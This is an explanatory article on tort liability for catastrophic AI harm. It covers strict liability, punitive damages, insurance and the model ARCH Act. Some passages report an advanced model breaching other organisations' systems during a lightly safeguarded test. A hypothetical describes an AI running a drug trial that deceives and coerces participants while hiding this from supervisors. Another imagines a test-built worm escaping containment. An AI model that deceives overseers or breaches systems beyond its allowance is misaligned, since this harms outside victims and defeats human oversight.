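# Liability for Catastrophic AI Risk: Strict Liability, Punitive Damages and Mandatory Insurance, and Why Few Legislatures Adopted Them

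## What liability can do about very large risks

Liability for catastrophic AI risk concerns who pays, and under what legal rules, when an advanced AI system causes very large-scale harm. The companies at issue are the few frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable AI models. The feared harms range from a computer worm that damages machines around the world to a biological weapon that terrorists build with a model's help. Some legal scholars want liability to be the main check on these companies, ahead of licences, safety rules and inspections. Legislatures have enacted very little of the usual proposals, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) brings together: strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some AI uses, and wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes.

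### How a tort claim works

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue without permission from a prosecutor or regulator. The injured person is the plaintiff, and the person or company she sues is the defendant. If the plaintiff wins, the court orders the defendant to pay her money, called damages. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law. Judges built most of it case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute.

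Most accident cases depend on whether the defendant was negligent. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so, that this failure caused her injury, and that this kind of injury was foreseeable. In AI cases, the failure to take reasonable care is likely to be hard to prove. As Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the leading advocate of AI liability, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and under current law "don't build the system" does not count as one.

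Strict liability removes that burden. The defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from his pet tiger. Courts reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when done carefully. A careful company pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that its precautions fail to prevent. Strict liability makes it pay for those too, which gives it a reason to ask whether the activity is worth the remaining risk.

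Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and courts normally award them only against malicious or reckless defendants. Economists also see them as a way to make companies pay for harm to victims who don't sue. If only one victim in four sues, a company that pays each plaintiff exactly her loss pays for a quarter of the harm it did. Awarding each plaintiff four times her loss would make the company pay for all of it.

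Several defendants, such as a model's developer and the firm that deployed it, may cause a single harm. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that defendant must then recover the others' shares from them. The rule protects the plaintiff when one defendant is bankrupt or otherwise cannot be made to pay. Many American states have restricted it.

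### What existing law would do after a large AI accident

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an article for the legal website Lawfare, describes a useful hypothetical case. To test what their new model can do, researchers at an AI company prompt it to create a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes great property damage.

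The owners of those machines could sue even without an AI statute. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the general duty of reasonable care already applies to AI developers and exposes them to considerable liability, especially if they skip rigorous safety procedures.

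A jury would then have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and it would look at what other developers do. If most of them take a certain precaution, leaving it out is strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey therefore advise developers to test for dangerous capabilities, monitor use, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. But following common practice may not protect a developer if the whole industry is lax. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, and infers that voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal force. Breaking an official safety rule can likewise be strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, while obeying it helps the defendant but does not end the case, unless a legislature says otherwise.

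The outcome is harder to predict if a criminal, rather than the company's own test, sets off the worm. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrong if the wrong was foreseeable. To show that it was, plaintiffs can point out that AI companies discuss misuse publicly and take precautions against it, but defendants can reply that many of the feared misuses have never happened. Some courts also reject such claims even when the misuse was foreseeable, as several have in suits against gun makers. The RAND report says a similar split among the states over AI would not be surprising.

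Liability also covers purely financial harm poorly. Van der Merwe and his co-authors imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and they think the developer would plausibly be liable. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing economic loss, as distinct from injury or property damage, only in narrow circumstances. In his example, a negligently built sales agent defrauds a consumer, and she has no negligence claim against anyone. The same rule may bar a claim in the bank-account case. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. State courts have not settled whether a model is a "product" and therefore subject to the partly strict rules on defective products.

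So the victims of the worm would have a real case, but they would sue in many states under different rules. Most claims would settle before a final judgment, which could take years. The total damages and settlements might bankrupt the developer. That prospect gives a company a serious reason to spend more on containment, but liability beyond the point of bankruptcy adds no further reason.

### Why a trillion dollars of harm costs no more than ten billion

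Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. A developer that releases a risky model collects the revenue, while people who never dealt with the company bear part of the risk. The developer will therefore release too many risky models and take too few precautions, even if nobody there wishes anyone harm. Liability corrects this by making the developer pay for the damage. If the company must pay for all of it, a precaution that prevents two million dollars of expected damage (the probability of the damage multiplied by its size) is worth two million dollars to the company, and it will buy the precaution at any lower price without an official ordering it to.

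The correction stops working once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion from its assets and insurance. It faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, which a precaution would cut to 1 in 2,000.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm the precaution prevents | Expected payment it saves the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
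| $10 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $5 million |

In the last row, the precaution is worth $500 million to the world but only $5 million to the company. A firm motivated only by liability would not spend $6 million on it. Its executives may have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, such as their own survival, but liability gives them no further incentive to prevent harm beyond the first $10 billion.

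Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay all it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to take care. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *L* the loss and *A* the injurer's assets. The socially optimal *x* minimises *x + p(x)L*, but a risk-neutral injurer under strict liability minimises *x + p(x)A*. When *A* is smaller than *L*, each extra dollar of care reduces the injurer's expected liability by less than it reduces society's expected loss. The injurer therefore spends too little on care, and with few enough assets it spends nothing. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may run the plant with too little care, and it may build a plant that should not be built.

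One of his results, that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence, is awkward for advocates of strict liability. If the courts treat the precaution as the reasonable minimum, the $10 billion company expects to pay $10 million without it (a thousandth of $10 billion) under either rule. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, so it is worth up to $10 million. Under strict liability, it only halves the expected bill, so it is worth $5 million. If the precaution costs $8 million, the company buys it under negligence but not under strict liability. However, a company that escapes liability under negligence never pays for the 1 in 2,000 chance that remains, so it may carry on an activity that does more harm than good. The advantage of negligence also exists only if a court can say what the right level of care is, which for frontier AI would take more knowledge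 than anyone has.

Joint and several liability slightly increases the amount plaintiffs can collect, because they can reach the assets of more than one company. Five companies with $10 billion each could pay $50 billion, a twentieth of the trillion. When a reader proposed the rule as a remedy in the discussion below Weil's summary, Weil replied that it raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten and doesn't help if nobody is left to sue. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it, or that no court would be left to order payment. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* holds that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such risks. This is a prediction, and people who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely reject it. Anyone who accepts it has to conclude that ordinary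 damages would not make developers pay for most of the expected harm.

### Shavell's criteria, applied to frontier AI

An injurer's inability to pay for the full harm is one of four considerations that Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, uses to decide when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should rely on rules set beforehand. The others are who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer would actually face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

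Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than officials, because it lets the companies choose their precautions and makes them pay for any harm that results. AI developers know their models better than any agency does, and van der Merwe and his co-authors accept this as a point in favour of tort. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that timing also favours liability. A regulator has to estimate a model's risk before release, while a jury estimates it after a particular system has failed in a particular way and can use that failure as evidence.

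But superior knowledge helps only if the company acts on it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors fear a winner's curse, in which the firms most eager to release models are those that judge their models safest, rightly or wrongly. A developer convinced that its risk is zero will ignore any liability attached to that risk. Some of the necessary knowledge also does not exist yet. Weil says that no one knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and concludes that no regulator could write adequate rules. The same ignorance makes it hard for a developer to estimate its potential liability.

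Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the accident. A frontier developer can compensate a few hundred people whom a faulty model has injured, and liability for such harm gives it roughly the right incentive, but it cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic.

Whether victims would sue depends more on the kind of harm than on its size. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax fits better than a lawsuit because the contribution of a ton of carbon dioxide is easy to measure, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects AI risk to be hard to measure in advance, but thinks people can often trace the harm to one system and its developer. That seems right for the escaped worm, but not for a woman who loses her bank password to a thief with an AI tool, since, as van der Merwe and his co-authors observe, she may never learn that AI was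 involved. Election interference and misinformation injure no one in a way that tort law recognises, and both sides of the Lawfare exchange leave them to other policy tools.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only after someone has been harmed, while an inspectorate costs money every year. The advantage shrinks when there are only a few firms to inspect. Trials about frontier AI would also be expensive, because courts would need technical evidence on what reasonable care required, and experts without close ties to the companies are scarce. Strict liability would save part of that cost, as Weil argues, because the court would not have to decide whether the company was careful.

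Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, and that using both generally works better. Frontier AI fits that description well, because developers know more than officials and could cause far more harm than they could pay for. His criteria do not settle whether liability or regulation should be the main instrument, which was the subject of the 2024 exchange.

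### Centrepiece or gap-filler

The liability-first view is that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI, with regulation filling the gaps. Van der Merwe and his co-authors instead give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

They still want tort law, for several reasons. It applied to AI from the start, when the United States had little or no regulation of frontier development. It can adapt case by case while a regulator is still revising its rules. Lobbyists find it harder to win over courts in fifty states than one agency. It also gives companies a second reason to obey safety rules and some reason to exceed them. They are wary of liability shields, which free a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions, because a shielded developer has little reason to do more than the conditions require.

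They argue against relying more heavily on tort because a company can pay only so much, and because judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms when they find it unfair. They also doubt that tort works quickly enough, since a suit can last years or even decades, and most claims settle, which gives courts few chances to clarify the law.

Weil argues that the central problem with frontier AI is an externality, since developers impose risks they do not bear, and that liability is the way to make them bear those risks. He agrees that existing tort law cannot deter catastrophes, but thinks legislatures or courts can fix this by imposing punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it can still afford to. He thinks legislation would make liability work sooner, because a statute could announce the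 rules before the first big case, and companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay.

The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that strict liability would suppress useful work, since a developer pays for all the harm its models do but collects only part of the benefit. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue more generally that where innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, safety standards combined with reduced liability, or in some cases none, can leave society better off. Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, and still charge for the risks. This is sound economics, but it would require a legislature to pass two well-targeted policies instead of one, and a developer that faces the liability without the subsidy has a fair complaint.

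Weil has a stronger point about research. Regulation can make companies adopt known precautions, but it is bad at making them look for new ones, and in frontier AI the most important precautions may not exist yet. He says his opponents concede that only strict liability rewards this search. They did not concede quite that much, because they wrote that negligence can also push companies past what regulation requires. But their example is a firm that ignores standards most of the industry already follows, so it does not answer Weil's point about undiscovered precautions.

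To deal with overconfident developers, Weil would require liability insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, and it works much like a licence granted by an insurer instead of an agency. For the largest risks, then, even the liability-first position relies on someone outside the company to refuse permission in advance, so the two camps are closer than their titles suggest.

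Their remaining disagreement is mostly about prediction. Weil's punitive damages depend on warning shots, which are compensable accidents that show a far worse one was possible. He accepts that developers who expect few of these may rationally take too much risk, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but offers no evidence against them. He also grants that courts in one country may be unable to enforce judgments in another, that companies may be unable to keep out a hostile state's hackers, and that no plausible lawsuit could reach a developer whose published model merely spurs its rivals to race.

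Ramakrishnan, who helped write both the RAND primer and the Lawfare article, has since raised a more basic problem than developers' limited assets. A company that studies its model's dangers creates records that a plaintiff can later use against it, so the fear of lawsuits gives it a reason not to study them. In 2024 he and his co-authors thought legislation might fix this, for instance by replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks, so that what the company knew would matter less. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that no change in the liability rules could adequately fix it. Strict liability might fall short because a plaintiff must still prove that the model caused her injury, and the developer's own files may hold the best proof. Punitive damages for risks that never materialised would make those files even more damaging to the developer, since a jury would want to know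 how large the company believed the risk to be. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation is "urgently required" and that officials or independent experts should have the power to make sure developers investigate.

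## Strict liability for building and releasing frontier AI

Weil wants a frontier developer to pay for the harm its models cause even if it tested them thoroughly and added every safeguard its rivals use. He argues that frontier AI puts third parties at risk even when it is developed carefully. He adds that courts judging negligence look for a missing precaution and rarely ask whether the developer should have built or released the model at all.

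### Does the argument hold?

The claim that frontier AI endangers outsiders has become easier to defend. In 2024 Weil could cite a statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By July 2026 there was also evidence from actual break-ins. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes how an advanced OpenAI model, during a test with few safeguards, breached other organisations' systems at least four times, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. The known damage was small, since the model had mainly obtained the answers to a benchmark.

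Those breaches are weaker evidence that careful development leaves the risk in place. A court could find it careless to run a test with few safeguards, and then ordinary negligence would cover it. Weil has better evidence in Anthropic's letter to California lawmakers, which described best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". If nobody knows which precautions work, a company could follow all the recognised ones and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. This argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is, and almost every activity carries some risk even when done carefully.

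The most disputed claim is Weil's prediction that courts will examine AI developers' tests and safeguards but not the decision to release. He compares this to a case where a driver hits someone with his SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the British judge Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan argues that drivers do not have to justify driving at all, since society accepts its ordinary risks, but that society has not accepted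 the release of models that may behave dangerously and unpredictably. He looked for AI cases in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

*Catastrophic Liability* also gives an early example of a court that did not defer to industry custom. In 1932 the court found a tugboat deficient because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost.

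Ramakrishnan makes the stronger argument about what courts can do, but they may not do it, because judges sometimes rule that a company owes no duty when the only complaint is that it made a product at all. He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to kill himself, the jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. That would give many victims most of what strict liability offers, but it would not help someone injured by a model that did exactly what its user asked.

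Even if courts did examine every release, the two rules would give different results when the release was reasonable. If a jury finds that a model's benefits justified a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, and the accident happens, the victims bear the loss under negligence, but the developer bears it under strict liability. Someone who thinks a company should pay for harm even when the risk was worth taking can therefore accept Weil's conclusion without his claim that courts would examine releases too narrowly. Courts have long held that view about a small class of activities.

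### The law of abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine began with *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. Contractors had built the reservoir, and the mill owner himself had not been careless. The Lords held him liable anyway, because he had made a "non-natural" use of his land by collecting something there that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

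American courts adopted versions of this rule. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has summarised it in successive Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors:

- how high the risk is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk
- how common the activity is
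- whether it suits its location
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The Third Restatement (2010) instead requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

Foreseeability should be the easiest part to show, since developers publicly discuss the dangers of their own models. It is harder to show that the risk is "highly significant". Judges can draw on a long record of accidents when deciding about dynamite, but for AI-designed pathogens they would have to rely on experts who disagree. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability fits AI because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. That ignorance isn't evidence that the risk is large, although it does make it hard for developers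 to show that the risk is small.

The harm must also be physical. A pandemic or damage to a power station would qualify. As Porcaro acknowledges, courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injury and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data, so the OpenAI breaches might not qualify. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects.

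The Third Restatement's test applies to risks that remain when "everyone involved" takes reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care. The test therefore fits a model that causes harm on its own, despite its developer's and user's precautions, much better than it fits deliberate misuse.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the activity not be in common usage, and whether frontier AI meets it depends on how a court describes the activity. Millions of people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. Blasting is a helpful comparison for Weil, since many people benefit from tunnels and mines but few set off explosives. But a comment in the Third Restatement works against him. It treats electricity distribution as common even if a single company does it, because the wires reach most people's homes, as AI services also do.

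One reason for the common-usage exception is that people who all drive impose similar risks on one another. That reason does not apply well to frontier developers, who impose risks on outsiders that outsiders don't impose on them. Shavell went further in a 2018 article, whose title calls the restriction to uncommon activities "mistaken". But a court bound by the requirement that an activity be uncommon must still apply it, and Ramakrishnan expects it to become harder to meet. He cites an Anthropic co-founder's prediction, in April 2026, that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. If many developers have dangerous models, building them will look more common, even though the danger to the public may have grown.

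A court using the Second Restatement could still impose strict liability, because common usage is only one factor among several. The case for doing so would be strongest if the court defined the activity narrowly, for example as releasing models that can design pathogens. Under the Third Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability. Weil accepts that applying strict liability to AI training and deployment would significantly extend existing law.

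### The ARCH Act

A legislature can avoid these questions by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that would do this. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published it in July 2026 as a template with a blank for the state's name, and did not name any legislator who had introduced it. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would instead treat frontier models as products.

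The ARCH Act would hold only frontier developers liable. A company counts as one if it has carried out a training run above a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains, such as language and planning, and to cause catastrophic harm. Companies that deploy, resell or host the model would be exempt unless they share day-to-day management with its developer. Ordinary users and universities would also be exempt. Victims could still sue any of them under other laws.

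Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The deaths can come from separate events, because the bill counts all deaths caused by one developer's models over any twelve months. A hundred unrelated deaths from bad medical advice could therefore qualify, although few people would call them a catastrophe. If 99 people died and no other threshold was met, their families would have no claim under the bill.

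The Act would make a developer liable for sufficiently large harm, however careful it was. The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that the model had intelligence or intent, but it could still dispute that its model caused the harm. All frontier developers whose work contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, and they could recover from one another in proportion to their causal contributions. The Act would apply whenever the model was available in the state, even if the harm happened elsewhere.

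Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have. A developer could not use contracts to force victims into arbitration or shift its liability to customers. The state's attorney general could seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the violation disrupted critical infrastructure. Penalties would therefore be capped if a model caused a pandemic, but not if it caused a blackout. It is also unclear what would count as a "violation", because the strict liability section requires developers to pay for harm but doesn't prohibit any conduct.

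The bill has no formula for damages, so victims would presumably receive ordinary compensatory damages. It does not provide for punitive damages or require insurance. In its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute warns that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could cover, but the bill gives developers no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what they can pay. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing might save it from bankruptcy after a disaster, an argument they cannot make under strict liability.

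### A criminal uses a model to make a weapon

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen that kills 300 people. Under existing law, the families could sue the developer for negligence if the misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were unreasonably weak. Strict liability would be much harder to obtain. Courts have generally refused to impose it on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not come from improper use.

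Weil distinguishes AI from guns because AI developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses and permit good ones, while nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder. This is a reason to give developers an incentive to improve their safeguards. However, it also weakens the case for calling the activity abnormally dangerous, because reasonable care can remove more of the risk when safeguards can work better. *Catastrophic Liability* describes nuclear plant operators as responsible for harm that third parties cause, but it ties this responsibility to a failure to provide adequate security, so the nuclear industry is only a partial precedent.

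The ARCH Act would make the developer pay, because the 300 deaths exceed the threshold and the bill has no exception for crimes. The institute's summary uses help with a bioweapon as its example. The developer's best defence would be to dispute causation by arguing that the terrorist would have found the same help in scientific papers or from a rival's model. The bill gives courts no test for deciding whether he would have.

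Ramakrishnan's objection concerns more ordinary abilities. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a database and steal from it. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay merely for releasing a good tutor. One could limit strict liability to dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, but the boundary is hard to draw. The ability to attack a power grid unaided would count as dangerous, but it is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software would, or in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could decide only by weighing the risks of releasing each model against the justifications, as it would under negligence anyway.

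The ARCH Act instead uses the size of the harm to decide when strict liability applies. That test is easier to apply, but the developer of the programming tutor would still be liable if a former pupil disrupted the power grid and a court found that the tutor caused it.

### A stranger modifies a published model

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't take back the copies or watch how people use them. Suppose a company publishes a model in 2027, a stranger removes its safeguards in 2029, and a criminal uses the modified model to black out a region.

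Under negligence, a court would ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable. Ramakrishnan thinks it often might be, even for a model with powerful hacking abilities, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws and independent researchers can study it. He also gives a case where making the original developer pay seems unfair. A university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks no court would hold the developer liable unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. Courts have similarly protected makers of sound parts that other manufacturers built into defective products.

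The ARCH Act would make a developer that publishes weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from any model derived from it, for five years after release. The 2029 blackout would probably qualify, since the removal of safeguards is easy to foresee. The Act would not make the stranger liable unless he was also a frontier developer. Victims could sue him under other laws, but he probably couldn't pay the damages.

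The clause on published weights fits badly with the rest of the bill. The general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, foreseeable or not, and has no five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule, a developer can reduce its liability by publishing the weights. If the clause adds to the general rule, the five-year limit protects hardly anyone. The clause also applies to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines. A legislature would have to settle these points before using the text.

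Publication also makes the harm harder to trace. A company can record what users do with a model on its own servers, but not what a criminal does with a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer may therefore face less liability if it chooses the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, courts at least count publishing without a good reason against the developer, which they do not do under strict liability.

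### Benefits the developer doesn't collect

Weil wrote in his 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that most objections came from people who doubted either the catastrophic risk or that his proposals were politically feasible. Ramakrishnan takes the risk seriously but still rejects strict liability, mainly because developers receive only part of the benefit their models create.

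Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million before any liability, bring other people $400 million of benefits, and cause $200 million of expected harm. Society would gain a net $300 million, but a developer strictly liable for all the harm would lose $100 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it would release the model if it expected courts to find the release reasonable.

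Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. That works when the customers receive the benefits, but not when the benefits go to people who pay nothing, such as patients who gain from a discovery that a model made possible. He also suggests subsidising the benefits, which Shavell agrees with in principle. In the example, a subsidy of more than $100 million would make the release worthwhile again.

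But a subsidy for releasing the model would not affect how the company trains it to behave. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a few want to harm themselves. A developer that must pay for every case of self-harm, and earns nothing extra from a helpful answer, will make the model refuse too often, however large its general subsidy. To fix this, the government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers, which no legislature is likely to do. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven useful products such as vaccines from the market.

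This argument is strong against strict liability for all AI harms but weaker against a rule that covers only catastrophes, because a question about a painkiller carries almost no catastrophic risk. The ARCH Act loses some of that advantage by adding up separate deaths over a year. The argument also remains strong for abilities that are both very useful and very dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. A developer facing strict liability might withhold a model with such abilities from the people who would use it to protect hospitals and power stations.

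### Proving that the model caused the harm

Strict liability would remove one difficult question about causation. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness, and not merely its model, caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, she must show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Weil argues that this may be difficult because AI systems are opaque. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the model caused the harm.

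Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the causation requirement when it would defeat too many deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. He worries that this leniency depends on proof of negligence. If plaintiffs no longer had to prove negligence, judges might become stricter about causation and dismiss more cases, though he admits this is speculative.

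The ARCH Act partly avoids that danger because it preserves negligence claims, which a plaintiff could bring alongside a strict liability claim. It does little else about causation. The institute complains that the evidence is "locked inside" developers' labs, but the bill doesn't require developers to keep records of how people use their models or shift the burden of proof to them. The families of the terrorist's 300 victims would still have to prove that their relatives would not have died without the model's help.

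### Smaller developers

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, who fears that different liability rules in each state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The ARCH Act does not cover most of them, because few companies have trained a model above its threshold and it exempts those that only build on other companies' models. A small company that crossed the threshold would face the same rule as OpenAI and might leave the market. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court defended this kind of outcome, reasoning that the public is better off without a dangerous machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does.

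Without compulsory insurance, though, strict liability may favour small companies. A company with $50 million can lose at most $50 million, while one with $10 billion can lose 200 times as much in the same accident. Risky projects would therefore be cheaper to run in companies with little money. The ARCH Act prevents a large developer from exploiting this through a subsidiary whose AI work it manages, because the parent would also be liable. The Act doesn't address independent start-ups that have spent most of their money on training and have little left to lose.

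## Punitive damages for risks too large to insure

Strict liability gives a developer no reason to prevent catastrophic harm beyond what it could pay for. Weil wants courts to charge for the risk of that harm earlier, when a model causes a small accident that could have gone much worse. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the injury it caused.

### When nobody is left to sue

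The reasoning predates the debate over AI liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, calls the usual rule for setting the amount the "multiplier principle", under which the ideal penalty is the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

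On this view, a company that usually escapes suit should pay extra damages and one that always gets caught need not, and it hardly matters whether the company was well-meaning or reckless. Polinsky and Shavell allow a limited exception for malicious acts, where extra damages may be needed to take away a gain that society does not want anyone to have.

Weil applies this reasoning to AI developers, who would escape liability for a different reason. Polluters and fraudsters escape it because some victims never find out who harmed them, or don't think a lawsuit is worth the cost. An AI developer would escape it because human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and even the damages for a million deaths would be more than anyone could pay. The multiplier principle can't solve this by itself, because if the probability of payment is zero, the multiplier is infinite and there is no lawsuit in which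 to apply it. Weil therefore attaches the damages to a related accident after which the victims can still sue, the courts still function and the company can still pay. He calls this "pulling forward" the liability.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part without telling its human supervisors. Some fall ill and sue. Weil thinks the developer was lucky that the harm was no worse. Perhaps the system's only goal was to finish the trial, or it did not understand its situation well enough to attempt anything larger, but the developer could not have been confident of that when it released the system.

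### The formula

Weil sets out the calculation in a follow-up to his 2024 summary, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct for which no court could make it pay.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm, to all victims, for which courts could make the developer pay.
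- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how much that risk falls, in proportion, when precautions reduce her expected injury.
- *EA* is the average elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to all the harms in *CT*.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.

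The first fraction divides *N* among the plaintiffs in proportion to their losses. The second gives more to plaintiffs whose injuries came from the same weakness that could cause a catastrophe. A patient the system deceived would receive more than one it injured through an arithmetic error, because work on preventing deception is more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Because each elasticity is divided by the average, the total doesn't fall when all the accidents have little to do with the catastrophe. If every accident a system causes has an elasticity of 0.1, each plaintiff's ratio is still 1, and together they still receive all of *N*. The elasticities determine who receives the money and which injuries the company tries hardest to prevent.

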